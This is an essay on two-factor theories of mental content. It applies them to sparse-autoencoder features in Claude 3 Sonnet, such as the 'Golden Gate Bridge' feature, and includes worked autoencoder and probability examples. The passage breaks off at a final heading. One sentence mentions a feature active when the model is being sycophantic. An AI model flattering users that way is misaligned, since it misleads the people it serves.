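# Two-factor theories of content and what the features of neural networks refer to

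## Internal roles, outside referents and network features

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a thought is what the thought represents, such as that the kettle is boiling. Two-factor theories hold that this content has two components. The first is a representation's role in the thinker's reasoning, which depends only on what happens inside the thinker. The second is what the representation refers to, or the condition under which it is true, and this depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hartry Field and Ned Block developed well-known versions of the view in the 1970s and 1980s. Critics object that such theories do not explain why a particular role in reasoning goes with a particular thing in the world.

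A similar gap may exist in research on artificial neural networks. Researchers can now pick out patterns inside a large language model and name them after things outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The name refers to the bridge itself, but the researchers measure only the model's internal numbers, inputs and outputs.

### Two cases that pull content apart

The older case goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1892. "Venus" and "the Evening Star" name the same planet, so "Venus has set" and "the Evening Star has set" are true in exactly the same circumstances. Yet a person who does not know that they are the same planet can rationally accept the first sentence and reject the second. Carruthers's test for such cases, in *Content for psychology*, is that two thoughts differ in sense (Frege's word for the way a thinker thinks of something) if somebody could rationally take different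 attitudes to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses the example of "table salt" and "sodium chloride". A cook may be sure that table salt dissolves and have no opinion about whether sodium chloride does.

Since the two names share a referent, the difference between them must lie elsewhere, and an obvious place to look is what the thinker does with them. The conceptual role of a representation, also called its inferential role, is the part it plays in inference, in decision and in the passage from input to output. To have the concept *vixen*, on this approach, is to be ready to move from "it is a female fox" to "it is a vixen", and from there to "it is a mammal". A role is short-armed if it stops at the boundary of the system and long-armed if it includes the system's dealings with things outside. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the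 line further in, at the edge of language, so that a link to perceptual experience already makes a role long-armed.)

Hilary Putnam described the opposite case, in which the role is the same but the referents differ. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid that people call "water" is a substance other than H₂O, with a long formula abbreviated to XYZ. XYZ fills the lakes and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from H₂O. Suppose a person on Earth has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth (ignoring that human bodies contain water), and neither knows any chemistry. Each hears that water is H₂O and believes it. As Carruthers retells the argument, the belief on Earth is true and its counterpart on Twin Earth is false, so they can hardly be the same belief, although nothing inside the two heads differs. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*,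 used the case against the assumption that a speaker's inner psychological state determines what a word applies to.

The argument depends on the judgement that XYZ is not water, and some philosophers doubt that Putnam was entitled to it. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that the judgement makes sense only if kinds such as water have essences, a commitment Putnam later tried to distance himself from. Most of the debate has nevertheless started from Putnam's judgement, and the standard terms come from that debate. Narrow content is whatever part of a representation's content is fixed by the state of the thinker or system alone, so exact duplicates share it. Wide content depends on what the representation refers to, so it can differ between exact duplicates in different surroundings. The duplicates' thoughts about "water" have the same narrow content, if there is such a thing, and different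 wide content.

Carruthers, who defends narrow content, points out that he and the defenders of wide content agree that each particular thought has a truth condition, usually one involving things in the world. They disagree about whether the same thought could have had a different truth condition. Frege had hoped to avoid this choice, because on his account sense determines reference, so the way someone thinks of a thing settles which thing they are thinking of. The word "I" is a problem for this account, because everyone who uses it seems to think of themselves in the same way, but it refers to a different person each time.

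Narrow content and conceptual role are also different notions. Narrow content is whatever duplicates share, and a short-armed role is one candidate for it. Jerry Fodor proposed a thinner candidate, a function from surroundings to truth conditions. The duplicates' shared state yields a truth condition about H₂O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth, and its narrow content is nothing more than this function. Carruthers objects that this notion is too thin to distinguish the thoughts in cases like Frege's.

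### Features and how a sparse autoencoder finds them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in these activations that researchers treat as one unit of representation. In language models, neurons (single units with one number each) rarely match the things represented one to one. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation, which is that the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many unrelated features. Researchers call this superposition. It is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.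 However, activating one feature also slightly activates others, which is called interference.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and that its input covers three topics. Text about bridges produces the activations (2, 0), text about tax law produces (0, 2) and text about bread produces (3, 4). The first neuron responds to both bridges and bread, and the second to both tax law and bread, so anyone who watches only one of them will struggle to name it.

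A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. An encoder turns the activation vector **x** into a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

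Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, *b*ᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then adds up the feature directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, together with a constant vector **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average over many inputs:

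$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight.

For the toy layer, give the autoencoder three units with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and set **b** to zero. Let the encoder weights be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with constants 0, 0 and −2. The results are:

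| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Tax law (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Bread (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

Each topic now has a unit of its own, although the layer has only two neurons. The penalty matters because unit 1 at strength 3 and unit 2 at strength 4 would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for that solution and 0.5 for the single unit at strength 5, so training favours the single unit. The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. Lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 of error but reduces the total loss to 0.4975. Templeton and colleagues list this tendency to underestimate activations, known as shrinkage, among the weaknesses of their method.

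Anthropic researchers applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Anthropic did not publish the width of that layer, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts it at over 10,000. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the units in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Randomly chosen features were still easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

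### The feature that Anthropic labelled "Golden Gate Bridge"

In May 2024, Anthropic labelled feature 31,164,353 "Golden Gate Bridge" in the largest autoencoder it had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released that March. Newer models have long since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, but the feature is still the usual example among philosophers and interpretability researchers, and the observations behind it are unusually easy to state.

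Some findings about the Golden Gate Bridge feature concern its input role, or what makes it active. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well roughly 1,000 activating passages fit the label, and the passages with strong activations scored high. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable to have Claude interpret Claude, though the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

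Unlike its strong activations, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations fall on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may express how confident the model is or how central an example is, that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They also concede that they could not rigorously measure how reliably the feature becomes active when a text fits the label.

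The remaining observations concern the feature's output role, which is its effect on later computation and on the model's replies. Researchers study this by steering, which means setting the activation by hand and watching what changes. When the feature was held at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a steered version that the public could use for 24 hours, gives less extreme examples. The model would answer a question about how to spend $10 by recommending a drive across the bridge and paying the toll, and a request for a love story would produce one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Grindrod cautions that steering needs activations well above the normal range and often reduces the output to nonsense, but accepts that successful steering suggests the feature helps cause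 the output. This feature's input and output roles match, but later work has found that this is not true of every feature.

All of these observations are about text, images and numbers. Nobody varied anything about the bridge itself. Saying that the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge therefore adds a claim about a particular object in San Francisco. Anthropic's wording moves between different claims. The paper at one point describes the feature as responding to "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", which is a claim about inputs. The announcement refers to the concept of the bridge, and the short label names the bridge. The results with pictures and other languages are strong evidence against the view that the feature merely tracks an English phrase, but they do not settle whether it stands for the bridge, a topic, or a bundle of descriptions that the bridge happens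 to satisfy.

The word "feature" causes part of the trouble. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a component inside the model and for the property or thing that the component is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the physical or computational item that carries a content the vehicle, and distinguish it from the content itself. In this case, the vehicle is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the content, if the label is right, involves a bridge. The word "feature" is best kept for the vehicle, and "feature label" for the words used to describe what it represents.

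Finding a vehicle does not show what it represents. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and a modest number could rebuild many words, but the strips would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Units can therefore allow good reconstruction without being part of any meaning. Chalmers adds that even a fitting label may mislead. One feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark this trait without representing it.

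### Three questions about a label

If the label is correct and the feature does stand for the bridge, something must make that so. Chalmers distinguishes stating what a symbol means from stating the conditions in virtue of which it means it. For example, "+" means addition, perhaps because of how a community uses it. A label states only what the feature stands for. On Twin Earth, an exact copy of Claude 3 Sonnet could be trained on identical text that people wrote about a different bridge with the same name and look. Every activation would match, so no measurement of the activations could tell the two models apart. Whether the two features would have different referents depends on what fixes reference.

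When the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, it pushes the model towards talk of fog, tolls and San Francisco, as one would expect given what it stands for. Now suppose a feature had the same referent but pushed the model towards talk of yeast and ovens. That description may make no sense, or it may describe a real possibility that training happens to prevent. A full account of what fixes the referent might not settle which, because it could correctly identify the bridge as the referent and still leave it a coincidence that the feature promotes talk of fog. Critics of two-factor theories raise the same problem about human thought, asking what makes a thought's role match its referent.

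Interpretability researchers study a feature by looking at what activates it and what happens when they change it. Either test might be good evidence of what the feature refers to without being what determines the reference. In Putnam's Twin Earth story, the crew of a spaceship from Earth at first suppose that "water" means the same there as at home, then correct themselves when they discover that the local liquid is XYZ. The chemical analysis changes what the crew believe about the word but, on Putnam's view, not what the word refers to, because the inhabitants had been talking about XYZ all along.

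## The view that content has two factors

Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) builds its two-factor theory on cases like Frege's and Putnam's. In Block's version of Frege's case, someone who knows that Cicero orates, but not that Cicero is Tully, cannot make use of the fact that Tully orates.

Block's theory specifies both the conceptual role of each sentence and the circumstances in which it is true. He does not commit to a particular account of reference, but a causal theory would do. On such a theory, a name refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's use of it. Field had published a precise version of the conceptual-role component in 1977, and Colin McGinn and Brian Loar each published a two-factor theory in 1982.

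### Why role and reference are both needed

Suppose a man named Ned Block is crossing a road, thinks "I am in danger of being run over", and jumps aside. If he believes that he is Napoleon, he may think "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" and keep walking. The two thoughts are true in the same circumstances, so their truth conditions cannot explain why he jumps only in the first case. When two different people each think "I am in danger", both jump, although their thoughts have different truth conditions. In both comparisons, behaviour varies with the conceptual role of the thought rather than with its truth conditions.

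Block makes the same point about duplicates. He imagines standing beside a swimming pool with his trousers on fire, thinking that water puts out fires. His duplicate on Twin Earth has a matching thought beside a pool of XYZ. Both jump in, and it would be strange to give the two jumps unrelated explanations.

Block also argues from the way psychologists explain differences between people. They measure how much people vary in some trait and attribute the variation to genes, environment and the interaction of the two. In his example, half the passengers on a tour bus are from Earth and half are from Twin Earth, and the two groups do not differ in any relevant way in their genes or in the stimulation that has ever reached the surfaces of their bodies. If psychologists classify beliefs by what they refer to, half the passengers believe that water is wet and the other half do not. Neither genes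 nor stimulation could account for this difference, and the factor behind it would have no effect on any protein or synapse. Block concludes that psychology needs a way of classifying beliefs that ignores such differences. The argument does not show that psychology should always classify beliefs this way, and he does not claim that it should.

Explaining behaviour by the role of a thought can seem trivial, as when a person's jump is explained by a thought whose role includes a tendency to cause jumping. Block replies that biologists once identified genes by their effects too, and their explanations were not empty. An entity with several effects can be detected through one and then used to explain another. The sickle-cell gene, for example, causes anaemia in people with two copies and makes people with only one copy resistant to malaria. Biologists could also later identify the gene independently,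 as a stretch of DNA. Block hopes that something similar will be possible for mental representations, but admits that this is harder because each representation must have a reasonably stable physical form.

Reference is needed for truth, as Putnam's case shows, and also for much of what people communicate to one another. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) discusses Fodor's example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, so her thoughts about water lacked the connections with sight and sound that other people's have. She and a sighted speaker could still mean the same thing by "Water tastes great", and a two-factor theorist can explain this by saying that they were referring to the same stuff. Reports of belief often depend on reference too. Pitt, in *Loar’s Compromised Internalism*, points out that people can usually anticipate what somebody will do, and tell others,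 if they know what the person is referring to and attributes to it, without knowing exactly how the person thinks of it.

Another reason Field relied on reference, according to Block, was that he doubted anyone could compare conceptual roles across people, since people differ in so many background beliefs. By 1984 Field had doubts about reference too, and he suggested a view on which philosophers would give up meaning and content altogether.

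According to Senor's *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology* (1992), McGinn argues that internal representations help to produce behaviour partly because of how they represent the organism's surroundings. One factor must therefore explain what a representation does within the organism, and the other must identify what it stands for outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* credits McGinn and Tyler Burge with noticing, soon after Putnam's 1975 paper, that Putnam's point about the meanings of words extends to the contents of beliefs. This gave McGinn a reason to apply the second factor to thoughts as well as words.

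The division also lets two-factor theorists answer a standard complaint about theories that base meaning on role alone. Fodor once mocked the idea that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is a set of instructions for finding a certain sentence in a library book. If it were, he said, the question would not be about Napoleon. Fred Dretske complained that no amount of processing makes symbols represent anything, just as no amount of cranking makes ice cream without cream. Block accepts both points against a theory that expects role to settle what a sentence is about, but he thinks a two-factor theory already has what Dretske says is missing, because it uses reference to settle that.

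### Two aspects of one content, or two contents

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", which means taking meaning, removing its relation to the world and assuming that what remains is still a kind of meaning. Block answers that he never needed that assumption. Hitting someone involves a relation between two people, and one part of it, moving one's fist forward, concerns only the hitter. He likewise thinks of narrow content as one aspect or determinant of content, and does not mind if readers refuse to call it content.

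Loar's version is different, and it changed over time. In the early 1980s, by Block's account, he applied conceptual roles only to an internal language of thought, if people turned out to have one. He explained the meaning of public language by speakers' intentions, because he did not want a theory of meaning to depend on a speculative claim about how the mind works. Block accepts that risk and assumes that thinking consists at least partly of operations on structured internal symbols. He gives each English word the role of the internal symbol with which the brain regularly pairs it. He compares the brain to a computer that accepts and displays decimal numbers but calculates in binary. The computer translates automatically between the two, so an observer can treat the "7" on the screen as having the same role as the binary 111 inside.

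According to Pitt, Loar in 1988 distinguished psychological content, which depends on how an individual conceives of things, from social content, which depends on what their words mean in the community. His example is Paul, who wrongly thinks that two different kinds of animal are called "cats". Others may truly report both that Paul believes cats have tails and that he believes cats do not have tails. Paul is not being irrational, because he never connects the two beliefs in his reasoning.

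Pitt objects by adding to the story. Suppose that one of Paul's two kinds is a salamander that looks like a cat, and that he takes his neighbour's pet for one of these. When he mutters that the cat is back, his aunt reports that he believes there is a cat in the yard. His belief now has the social content that a feline mammal is in the yard and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there, and Paul knows that nothing can be both. Pitt finds it implausible that a single belief could have two contradictory contents. The objection is serious for Loar, who assigns two contents to one state. It has less force against Block, for whom role and reference are not separate contents. Senor stresses that neither factor in Block's theory is enough by itself to pick out a proposition.

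### Field's roles as conditional probabilities

Field defined conceptual role in terms of a person's degrees of belief, which he treated as probabilities. Dietz, who uses Field's idea in a discussion of indefiniteness, describes conceptual roles as constraints on which distributions of belief are reasonable. Logical truths, for example, must receive the highest degree of belief and logical falsehoods the lowest.

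The conditional probability P(*A* | *S*) is the person's degree of belief in *A* on the supposition that *S* is true. On Field's definition, *A* and *B* have the same conceptual role for a person if and only if

$$P(A \mid S) = P(B \mid S) \quad \text{for every other sentence } S$$

Consider a student who has come across the names "Cicero" and "Tully" in different books. She thinks there is one chance in five that they belong to the same man, and she has no idea whether either man orates. Her degrees of belief might be as follows:

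| | Both orate | Only Cicero orates | Only Tully orates | Neither orates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are one man | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| They are two men | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Her degree of belief in "Cicero orates" is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.5. "Tully orates" also comes to 0.5, so her plain degrees of belief do not distinguish the two sentences. Now let *S* be "A witness says that Cicero gave a speech". She thinks such testimony 80% likely if Cicero orates and 20% likely if he does not, and she thinks it bears on Tully only through what it indicates about Cicero. For Cicero the calculation is

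$$P(\text{Cicero orates} \mid S) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

For Tully she has to go through Cicero. The table gives "Tully orates" a probability of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 if Cicero orates, and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 if he does not. Therefore

$$P(\text{Tully orates} \mid S) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

One sentence *S* that gives unequal results is enough to show a difference in role. The student's two sentences therefore have different roles for her, although they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

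A historian who is certain that Cicero is Tully gives probability zero to the cases in which only one of them orates. The testimony raises both sentences to 0.8, and learning any other sentence to which she gives a nonzero probability would also leave the two equally probable, so they have the same role for her. A more cautious historian might leave one chance in a thousand that Cicero and Tully are two men. With the other assumptions unchanged, her probabilities after the testimony are 0.8 and 0.7997, so her two sentences still differ in role by Field's definition. The definition doesn't measure how much roles differ, so it puts her in the same category as the student.

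### Block's roles as causes and effects

Block calls Field's account suggestive but does not adopt it, partly because conditional probabilities are not quite causes and effects. For Block, conceptual role is causal role described abstractly. The culinary role of herring, for instance, includes only the causes and effects connected with human dining, and leaves out any effect herring have on penguins. Similarly, the conceptual role of a printed word leaves out the effect of newsprint on whatever people wrap in it.

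His main example is a symbol for "if … then". He writes the sentences of the internal language in capitals and supposes that one of them is FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow expresses the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, if the sentence has effects of this kind, other things being equal:

- Together with FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to make the system write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
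- Together with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to prevent the system from writing FELIX IS A CAT and to make it write FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- Together with the question IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

This description leaves out what the arrow means, as it must, because Block wants to explain meaning by something else. He admits that describing the roles of a whole language this way would be daunting, but he thinks a causal theory of reference faces a similar task. The third effect also has no obvious counterpart in Field's definition, because a question does not have a degree of belief and starting a search is an event in the system.

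Block's other reason for not adopting Field's account is that it does not explain how people arrive at new ideas. A Bayesian model represents learning as a change in degrees of belief in response to evidence, so the hypotheses must already be available. A scientist whose hypothesis fails may think of a modified version, and this step is part of how the ideas work in her reasoning. The model can adjust her confidence in the new hypothesis only once she has it. Block is less impressed by an objection from Gilbert Harman, who apparently complained that Field's thinkers never change their minds and only move from, say, 0.67 to 0.52. Block replies that, on the Bayesian view, changing one's mind consists of such shifts in degree of belief.

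### Two open questions about role

Block says the crucial question for his theory is what counts as the same role, and he does not have a criterion. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, they may have different concepts, or they may share a concept and disagree about tigers. The same question arises if they differ over the inference from "tiger" to "animal", and it is not clear that the two cases differ in kind.

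Block objects to counting only inferences that hold by definition, because "cat" and "dog" would then have the same meaning. The two words differ mostly in information such as that cats can probably purr. Adding the inference from "is a cat" to "is not a dog" would separate the words within one person's vocabulary, but it would not help match one person's words with another's. Block suggests comparing meanings by degrees of similarity along several dimensions, instead of classing them as the same or different. This would suit the Cicero case, where the cautious historian's two sentences have almost the same role and the student's do not. However, this is a proposal for a theory, and Block does not say what the dimensions are or how to measure them.

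Block also leaves open whether roles describe how people actually reason or how they ought to reason, and how much they should be idealised. Harman calculated that a thinker with thirty propositions of evidence would need about a billion conditional probabilities, since thirty propositions, each true or false, can combine in 2³⁰ ways. Nobody keeps such a record, so roles of Field's kind must be highly idealised. This is a problem for two-factor theorists, who included role because it explains what people in fact do. If roles instead stay close to what people do, they may include common mistakes, such as the gambler's belief that a run of red makes black more likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Field, Loar and Block as naturalists about role, in contrast with normativists such as Robert Brandom, for whom role depends on the inferences a thinker ought to make.

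Because so much is undecided, Block describes his proposal as more a framework for a theory than a theory. He defends it by comparing it to causal theories of reference, whose central idea clearly explained something even though no detailed version had won general agreement.

### How role settles the kind of reference

Block holds that, of the two factors, role and reference, role is primary because it determines the nature of reference. His argument begins with a story from Saul Kripke. Suppose that Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did, but was a travelling Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about being found in the bulrushes and seeing the burning bush. One can describe this situation by saying either that Moses did not do what the Bible ascribes to him or that there never was a Moses.

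Kripke persuaded most philosophers that the first description is right. If it is, "Moses" refers to the man who is causally connected in the right way with people's use of the name, whether or not he fits what they believe about him. The second description would be right if, as the cluster theory holds, the name referred to whoever satisfied enough of the descriptions people associate with it.

Block argues that the causal theory is true of names, and the cluster theory false, because of how names function in thought, particularly in thought about counterfactual circumstances. When people suppose that nobody did the things attributed to Moses, they tend to think MOSES DID NOT DO THEM rather than MOSES DID NOT EXIST. This tendency is part of the name's conceptual role, and people can discover it by reflection, without investigating ancient Egypt. If they had tended to think MOSES DID NOT EXIST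 instead, the cluster theory would have been true of the name.

When people reflect on a story, their reactions are evidence of how a term functions, but those reactions can be distorted. Block recalls that many philosophers once felt that there was something semantically wrong with "I just drank a glass of H₂O", probably because it mixes scientific and everyday words. On his account, the term's functioning itself makes a theory of reference true of it.

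The last step is to apply that theory to the thinker's surroundings. If *r* is the role of a term and *e* the surroundings, the account has the form

$$\text{referent} = R_r(e)$$

where *R*ᵣ is the rule of reference that goes with role *r*. Two thinkers with the same role share the rule, but they share the referent only if their surroundings supply the same one. The role determines the nature of reference without determining the referent.

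Block illustrates this with "water" on Earth, Twin Earth and a third planet, Triplet Earth. Suppose the lakes of Triplet Earth contain a third liquid, and the people on all three planets use "water" in the same way. The table compares their word with an imaginary one that refers by description to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain.

| Planet | Local liquid | Referent if the word works causally | Referent if the word works by description |
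|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | H₂O | All three liquids |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | All three liquids |
| Triplet Earth | The third liquid | The third liquid | All three liquids |

In the causal column, the word's role stays the same while its referent changes from planet to planet. Along each row, the surroundings stay the same, and a change in role changes the range of things the word applies to. The astronauts in Putnam's story were using "water" in the causal way, since they took back their first report once they learned that the liquid was XYZ. Speakers who used the word descriptively would have reported that water comes in more than one chemical kind.

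Other people can also affect what a word refers to. Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although in his community "arthritis" applies only to ailments of the joints. An exact duplicate of this man might live in a community where the word also covers pains like his, and Burge argued that the duplicate would mean something different by it. Block thinks the referential factor may be able to account for this difference, because the causal chain that fixes what a person's word refers to might run through people who know more about the disease. He leaves open whether the theory needs a third, social factor instead.

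Only a small part of a term's role seems to settle its rule of reference. Block notes that people infer from "water" to "colourless", but he would still refer to the same liquid if he believed that pure water had a bluish tinge. He tentatively suggests that the part that matters may be the same for all natural-kind words, such as "water" and "gold". If so, these words share a single rule, something like "the kind that has the right causal connection with uses of this word", and differ in referent only because their causal histories differ. The rest of the role of "water", including people's readiness to drink water or pour it on a fire, helps explain behaviour but does not help select H₂O. Block's rule would therefore assign the word a referent even if the rest of its role suited gold better, and critics direct the linking objection at this consequence.

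## The objection that nothing holds the two factors together

The linking objection, which Fodor raised in the third chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that a two-factor theory cannot explain why a given role goes with a given reference or truth condition. His main target there was meaning holism, the view that a belief's content depends on everything the thinker treats as relevant to whether the belief is true. He thought the best argument for holism came from theories that base content on role, so he set out to refute those theories, including the two-factor version.

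Anyone who explains content by role has to say how a thought's role relates to what the thought is about. According to Senor, who quotes the argument at length, Fodor considers two answers. The first is that role determines what the thought is about, but Fodor takes Twin Earth to rule this out. The second is that causal connections with the world determine it separately, but then nothing in the theory ensures that role and reference match. A thought's causal connections might give it the truth condition that dogs are animals, while its role gives it the truth condition that grass is purple.

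Fodor and Ernest LePore devoted a chapter of their book *Holism* (1992) to Block. According to Block's *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993), they ask why a sentence could not have the inferential role of "Water is wet" but be true if and only if four is a prime number. This example and Fodor's are mismatch cases, in which a supposed representation has a role that suits one content and the truth condition of an unrelated one.

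Critics use such cases to argue that a two-factor theory contradicts itself or, more weakly, that it doesn't explain why role and reference fit together.

### The charge of contradiction

Fodor argues for a contradiction from the case of the duplicates, or Twins, on Earth and Twin Earth:

1. XYZ is what causes the Twin's thoughts about "water", so his thought "Water is wet" is true because XYZ is wet.
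2. The role of a thought determines which proposition it expresses.
3. The Twin's thought has the same role as its counterpart on Earth.
4. The thought on Earth expresses the proposition that water is wet, so the Twin's thought expresses it too.
5. That proposition is true only if water is wet, and XYZ is not water.

It follows that the Twin's thought both is and is not true because of facts about water.

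Senor rejects step 2 because no two-factor theorist has to accept it. Block denies that either factor alone picks out a proposition. McGinn represents a content as an ordered pair of a truth condition, which comes from the theory of reference, and a conceptual role. Only one member of the pair is a truth condition, so it has no other truth condition to conflict with.

Fodor's reason for step 2 was that he thought a theory of role must match roles with propositions. On such a theory, a thought expresses the proposition whose logical relations to other propositions correspond to the thought's causal relations to other thoughts. A proposition has its truth condition essentially, so a role matched with a proposition would also be matched with a truth condition. Senor accepts that anyone who explains all of meaning by role, as Harman does, would need to match roles with truth conditions in this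 way. A two-factor theorist does not need to, because reference supplies the truth condition and role adds how the thinker represents things.

Senor also argues that the theory Fodor describes would be even worse than Fodor says. If each factor supplied a truth condition and the two conditions were always the same, one factor would be redundant. If the conditions differed, a belief might be true when either held, but then a visitor from Earth who looked at XYZ and thought "That's water" would be right. Or the belief might be true only when both held, but then the wetness of water would not be enough to make "Water is wet" true. Senor concludes that Fodor has misdescribed the view.

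This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but it does not help with the missing explanation. McGinn's ordered pairs make the gap easy to see, because an ordered pair can have any two members. A pair that combines the truth condition that dogs are animals with the role of "Grass is purple" is as well formed as any other.

### What a mismatch would involve

If a role has no truth condition of its own, critics need another way to say when it suits one. They could say that a role suits a truth condition if, given that condition, the thinker mostly accepts the sentence when it is true, and the inferences to and from it mostly preserve truth.

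In one example, a sentence has the role of "Water is wet" but is true only if four is prime. Four is two times two, so the sentence is false whatever water is like. The thinker accepts it after putting a hand in a stream, or infers it from the true sentences "Water is a liquid" and "Liquids are wet". In Fodor's example, the thinker looks at a green lawn and rejects a sentence that is true because dogs are animals. In both examples, the thinker reasons in a way that would normally be sensible, but the evidence is irrelevant to whether the sentence is true.

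Toribio (1997) argues in *Twin Pleas* that psychologists have a reason to care about this, because they need truth to explain why the behaviour that people's thoughts prompt is generally successful. Someone who is thirsty and believes there is water in the jug will usually get a drink if the belief is true. If the belief were about prime numbers, its truth would not help explain why they got the drink. People's beliefs do help them get what they want, so role and reference must fit together fairly well in ordinary thinkers, and this fit needs explaining.

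### The dilemma for two-factor theorists

Fodor's argument can be extended into a dilemma:

- If role fixes reference, Twin Earth refutes the theory.
- If role does not fix reference, mismatch cases seem possible.
- If mismatch cases are nevertheless impossible, something other than the two factors must exclude them, and the theory is incomplete.

The claim about Twin Earth relies on Putnam's judgement that XYZ is not water and on the assumption that roles do not extend beyond the thinker. Two-factor theorists accept both, so they have to agree that role alone does not fix reference.

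Twin Earth shows that one role can go with two liquids that look alike and have the same uses, but not that the same role could go with dogs or the number four. A role could rule out most referents without narrowing them to one. To show that mismatch cases are possible, critics need the further premise that role and reference vary independently.

McGinn accepts this premise. By Toribio's account, he holds that the two aspects of a representation must be independent. He uses a theory of truth to account for reference and something like Field's probabilities to account for role, and he regards their independence as an advantage. The dilemma is therefore a serious difficulty for McGinn. Block is in a better position, because he thinks a term's role determines the rule by which its surroundings fix its referent.

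Whether the theory's incompleteness matters depends on what the theory was meant to explain. A doctor can define height and weight separately and leave physiologists to explain why taller people tend to be heavier, and a two-factor theorist might leave the fit between role and reference to psychologists in the same way. But in 1986 Block made explaining this fit part of his own task. The first requirement on his list for a theory of meaning was to explain how meaning relates to reference and truth, and he took this to include whether the two factors are independent and whether they fit together coherently.

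In 1993 Block replied that he was puzzled about why the objection should trouble two-factor theorists in particular, because anyone who thinks that sentences have both inferential roles and truth conditions faces the same question, including Fodor and LePore. Suppose, as on one kind of theory they discuss, that a symbol means *dog* because dogs cause people to use it. The symbol also has a role in reasoning, and someone still has to explain why it leads people to expect barking rather than something unrelated to dogs.

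Block is right that his critics face the question too, but this does not answer it. If a person's symbol for dogs had the role of "grass", a theorist who based content on causes alone could say that the person was thinking about dogs and had wildly false beliefs about them. But a two-factor theorist makes role part of the content, so she must say whether the mismatched pair is a content at all and, if it is, what the person believes.

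### What might exclude mismatches

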